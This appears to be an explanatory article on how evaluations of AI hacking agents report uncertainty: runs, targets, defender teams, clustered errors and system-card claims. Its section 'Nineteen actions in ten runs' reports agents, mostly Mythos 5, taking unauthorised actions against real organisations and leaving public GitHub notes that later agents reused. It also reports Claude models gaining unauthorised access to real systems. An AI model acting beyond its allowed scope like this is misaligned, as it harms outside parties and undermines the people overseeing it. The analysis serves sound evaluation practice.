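An error bar can describe variation between repeated runs on one network, between tasks or between networks. Its length doesn't show which, so readers need to know which of these the evaluator measured. The table compares seven evaluations from 2025 and 2026. One uses EthiBench, a protocol for comparing AI agents that search for security flaws, introduced in *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026). The exact intervals for Zero Energy are calculated from the published counts.

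| Evaluation | Runs | Networks or targets | Active defenders | Interval or test, and what it covers | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, open-weight models | 10 per model on the charted range | 1 charted | None | Lowest to highest of the ten runs | Open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months |
| AI Security Institute, Zero Energy | 12 and 11 completed by the two successful models | 1 | None | 74% to 100% and 72% to 100%, over runs | The models can break into a better-secured network without human help |
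| Erdem | 100 per model | 1 | None | 95% interval, over runs | How reliably agents attack one fixed target |
| Conde and colleagues | 3 per agent on each target | 3 | None | Standard deviation and Welch's t-test, over runs | How to compare agents, with no definitive ranking |
| Balassone and colleagues (2025) | 23 contests | 19 machines, by name | 1 AI model | Fisher's exact test, over 92 outcomes | AI doesn't inherently favour attackers |
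| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | Apparently 1 per setting | 4 with defenders | 2 AI models | No repeated runs to compare | AI defenders can sharply reduce an attacker's success |
| Lin, Jones and colleagues | 1 for each ARTEMIS configuration | 1 | None | No repeated runs to compare | ARTEMIS outscored nine of ten professionals |

Only two of the seven evaluations had active defenders, all of them AI models. Erdem made the most runs per model and one of the narrowest claims, which the paper's title limits to a fixed target.

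News coverage can also make repeated runs on one network sound like tests on several. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) calls the model's 12 runs on Zero Energy 12 tests, which a reader could easily take to mean 12 different networks.

### Shaded bands and ranges of months

In its study of open-weight models, the AI Security Institute charted how many steps of The Last Ones each model completed as it used more tokens. Most lines show the average of ten runs, with shading from the lowest run to the highest. Unlike a confidence interval, which narrows with more runs, this shaded band can only widen or stay the same.

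The band does help to predict the next run on the same range. If n past runs and one new run all come from the same distribution, the new one is equally likely to hold any rank among them. It falls outside the band only if it comes first or last, so the chance that it falls inside is

(n − 1) / (n + 1)

For ten runs this is about 82%, or slightly more if runs can tie. The band is too wide as an interval for the model's average on this range. If results are normally distributed, it is typically about twice as wide as a 95% confidence interval for the average. Two models' bands can therefore overlap even when their averages clearly differ. The band has no known coverage for results on other ranges.

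Averages can also mislead when the number of runs changes partway along a chart. In an earlier chart, AISI averaged 15 runs for some models up to 10 million tokens but only five from there to 100 million. The average can therefore rise or fall at 10 million tokens because the set of runs has changed. If the chart also showed a band from the lowest run to the highest, the band would typically shrink by about a third at that point, because five runs usually span a narrower range than 15.

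The two ends of the open-weight study's headline lag, "4 to 7 months", come from different kinds of test, so they are not the bounds of an uncertainty interval. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model the institute tested, matched a closed model released four months earlier. On ranges, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. Each match is uncertain, so the true lag could lie outside 4 to 7 months.

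The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as its closest competitors at all four difficulty levels. The hardest level, expert, had only eight tasks. If ρ (the correlation between attempts at the same task) were 0.6, a 50% success rate on those eight tasks would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points as an estimate of success on expert tasks in general. The institute also confirmed that the same closed models remained the closest matches when it used its full set of 96 tasks and a larger token budget. This check provides information about other tasks, which more attempts at the original 70 could not.

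Small gaps between models need the same care. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives four models' pass rates on AISI's expert tasks: 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7. All four percentages would fit 21 tasks with five attempts each. If that is the design, GPT-5.5 leads Mythos Preview by three attempts out of 105, which is enough to call it "among the strongest" but not "the strongest".

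### Claims in system cards

AI companies publish cyber results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and many of the claims are comparisons. In July 2026, Anthropic concluded from five capability evaluations and AISI's range tests that Claude Opus 5 was better at cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 but worse than Mythos 5. In September, it described Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the strongest models for cyber tasks it had released.

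A claim that one model is better in general gets more support from agreement between different evaluations than from a very precise result on one of them. Suppose a new model beats an old one on all five of Anthropic's evaluations. If the two were equally good and the evaluations independent, one or the other would win all five about 6% of the time, and four wins out of five would not be surprising.

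The number of models tested can also overstate the number of independent attackers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. Testing both with the safeguards off would therefore sample one attacker twice.

The Zero Energy results address only one of the two routes to OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. A model also qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The number of systems matters most for this criterion, so a hundred successful runs against one system would not show that a model meets it.

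OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports the evaluations that inform the Critical assessment in a separate section from its additional cyber results. This lets readers check how many targets the rating is based on.

Evaluators can also disagree because they used different targets. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and concluded that it could pose a meaningful risk to real-world systems, but that the abilities it observed did not include successfully attacking "fully hardened targets". AISI saw its Zero Energy results as support for the Critical rating. The two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened", or Irregular's targets may have been harder to attack.

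Irregular also reported that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on its individual network-attack challenges, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A perfect average is stronger evidence when it covers more challenges. If the model solved five randomly drawn challenges on every run, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of such challenges it can always solve would start at 48%. With fifty challenges, the interval would start at 93%.

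In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind studied several examples of high-impact cyberattacks, worked with experts to estimate the cost of each step, and considered how far AI could reduce those costs. Much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of attacks and the experts' estimates, and running the model more often would not reduce it.

Companies already write suitable caveats for other kinds of test. OpenAI warned in an update to the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. The same caution applies when an agent never beats the one defender team it faced.

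### Two studies of run-to-run variation

Researchers have begun to measure how much an agent's results change when they repeat a test. The largest such study here, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), concerns programming. It used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in real software. The study tested three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, which control how randomly the model chooses words. Each of the 12 combinations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

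For a given combination, the best and worst of the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation persisted at temperature zero, which in theory removes chance. In one pair of attempts at that setting, a model wrote the same 93 tokens (words or parts of words) before continuing with "search" in one attempt and "check" in the other. In the first attempt, the model then looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

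Bjarnason and colleagues recommend repeated passes and calculate how many an evaluator needs. With typical variation, nine passes per agent give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points, and 36 passes give the same chance of detecting a difference of 1 point. These numbers apply to differences on the same 500 tasks.

Their results also show that repeated passes add little precision to a claim about other tasks. Devstral-2, with the researchers' own scaffold and its usual temperature, averaged 63.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between passes. After ten passes, the standard error of its average on those 500 tasks is 1.1/√10, or about 0.35 points. The small variation between passes implies a ρ of roughly 0.74, so the standard error for similar tasks in general is about 1.9 points, compared with about 2.2 after a single pass.

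The same clustering affects claims about repeated attempts. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on the first attempt with one scaffold. If every task had a 34.4% chance of success each time, the model would solve about 88% of them at least once in five attempts. It actually solved 52.9%, because it kept failing the same tasks. If an agent beat one defender team in half its runs, it would be a similar mistake to conclude that it would beat 97% of teams at least once in five attempts.

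Conde and colleagues tested how well nine combinations of agent software and language model found flaws in three deliberately vulnerable web applications with 108 known flaws in total. Each combination attacked each application three times, always from a fresh installation. Significance tests are weak with so few runs, so the researchers recommend reporting two statistics. Welch's t-test assesses whether a gap between two agents could be due to chance, and it doesn't assume that both vary equally. Cohen's d is the size of that gap divided by the standard deviation between runs.

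In one comparison, the agents PentAGI and Strix used the same Claude model. PentAGI had the higher F1 score, which combines the share of flaws found with the share of reports that were correct. The p-value for the difference was 0.0577, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and the effect size (d) was 2.168. Conde and colleagues call this effect large, since it exceeds the conventional threshold of 0.8, and warn against dismissing it as noise.

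The warning is reasonable, but d adds less than it seems to. With n runs per agent, the test statistic is

t = d × √(n/2)

For d = 2.168 and n = 3, t is about 2.66 and the p-value is about 0.057, so d and the p-value contain almost the same information. With three runs each, two equally good agents would show a "large" effect in one direction or the other about 38% of the time. Samples this small also make d overstate the true effect by about a quarter on average, although Conde and colleagues describe d as independent of sample size. The usual correction reduces 2.17 to about 1.7.

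Both statistics also compare the gap with variation between runs on the same three targets. For judging whether the gap would hold on other applications, it is more relevant to compare it with how much it varies from target to target, and the sample size for that is three. Conde and colleagues warn that the order of the agents can shift substantially between targets. They found that Claude Code's false reports followed broadly similar patterns in repeated runs on the same application but differed between applications, which suggests that the target influenced false reports more than chance did.

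EthiBench also merges the flaws found across all three runs and scores them as one campaign. This measure suits security work, where clients often test the same system repeatedly. Merging nearly doubled the share of flaws that Strix found with Claude Sonnet. But three runs produce only one merged score, so estimating how much that score varies would take more sets of three runs.

### Software for clustered results

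Inspect, AISI's open-source framework for running evaluations, can calculate clustered standard errors if the user names the field that identifies each cluster. By default, it averages repeated attempts at the same task before calculating the overall score. This prevents an analyst from counting repeated attempts as separate tasks, but on a single range it leaves only one score.

AISI's HiBayES package fits hierarchical Bayesian models, like the one Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small samples. An analyst can include levels for runs, tasks and groups of tasks, and the model estimates the variation at each level. If a test has only one defender team, though, the estimate of variation between teams comes from the prior.

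The evalci library offers both ordinary and clustered confidence intervals. Chandrahas warns that two of its standard intervals for success rates, Wilson and Clopper-Pearson, assume independent scores. He directs users with correlated data to the clustered or bootstrap versions. The software can't detect that 40 rows came from the same team unless the analyst records the team in each row.

The library also corrects for making many comparisons. Nine models form 36 pairs, and at the 5% level nearly two pairs would appear to differ by chance even if all nine models were equally good. Chandrahas reanalysed published scores for nine models on a 14,042-question general-knowledge benchmark and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after this correction. EthiBench's nine combinations also allow 36 comparisons, and its p-value of 0.0577 was for one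 of them.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

A simple count can mislead readers who don't know what the evaluator counted. In July 2026, AISI discovered that some agents in a cyber test with internet access had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, which involved seven models and two ranges.

The 19 actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, so 8% of runs had a problem. Dividing 19 by 122 gives 16%, which overstates that share because some runs included several actions. The 8% figure also combines very different models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs.

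An exact 95% interval for Mythos 5's rate would be about 10% to 36% if its runs were independent, but they were not. AISI explains that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and arose mainly from one sustained line of activity. One agent left public messages on the software-sharing site GitHub explaining how to reuse accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. Resetting the range between runs could not have prevented this, because what the agent left behind was on the public internet.

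Some runs also shared a faulty prompt that made going beyond the intended task appear to be the only way to solve the challenge. AISI found the same behaviour in some runs with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt does not fully explain it. A useful report of the rate would give the number of actions, runs and connected lines of activity for each model, and would show the runs with the faulty prompt separately.

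The choice of denominator can matter even more. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The company found three of them in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of about one in 47,000. After finding the fourth, it searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, which makes the rate about one in 120 million.

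Neither figure is a good estimate of how often a model would do this when it had the chance. The larger search included many transcripts from tests unrelated to hacking. All four incidents happened in environments from the same evaluation partner, where a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. An estimate of how often such errors lead to incidents at other partners would therefore be based on only one partner with incidents.

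### A reporting form for one defender

An evaluator with only one defender team can still publish a useful result by reporting the counts at every level and claiming no more than they support. The form below does this for the hypothetical agent that attacked one company 40 times. In this example, the evaluator restored the network before every run, and all 40 runs finished.

| Item | Entry for the 40-run case |
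|---|---|
| Attacker | One model, with the same prompt, tools and token budget in every run |
| Definition of success | The agent copies the protected customer database before anyone shuts it out |
| Runs | 40 started, 40 completed, none excluded |
| Networks | 1 |
| Defender teams | 1, with one detection setup |
| Carry-over | Network restored before each run; team not replaced; results published in the order of the runs |
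| Result | 20 successes in 40 runs (50%) |
| 95% interval for this defender only | 34% to 66%, calculated over runs |
| Variation between defenders | Not estimable from these runs |
| 95% interval for the average across similar defenders, under assumed values of ρ | ρ = 0.05: 23% to 77%; ρ = 0.1: 16% to 84%; ρ = 0.3: 0% to 100% |
| Claim | "This agent copied the database in about half of its runs against this team on this network." |

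The last interval assumes the company was chosen at random from the defenders in question. If the evaluator chose it for its convenience or strong reputation, they should state that on the form, since no value of ρ corrects for a biased choice. The evaluator should also choose the range of ρ before seeing the results and explain the choice. Otherwise, it would be tempting to leave out values that make the interval uncomfortably wide.

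The claim needs the same limits in the title and summary, where most readers will see it. "AI agent beats corporate defenders half the time" would generalize a result for one team to all corporate defenders.

Publishing the result of every run also lets analysts combine tests. If ten evaluators each tested the same agent against a different team, using the same definition of success, an analyst could use their results to estimate how much the teams differ.
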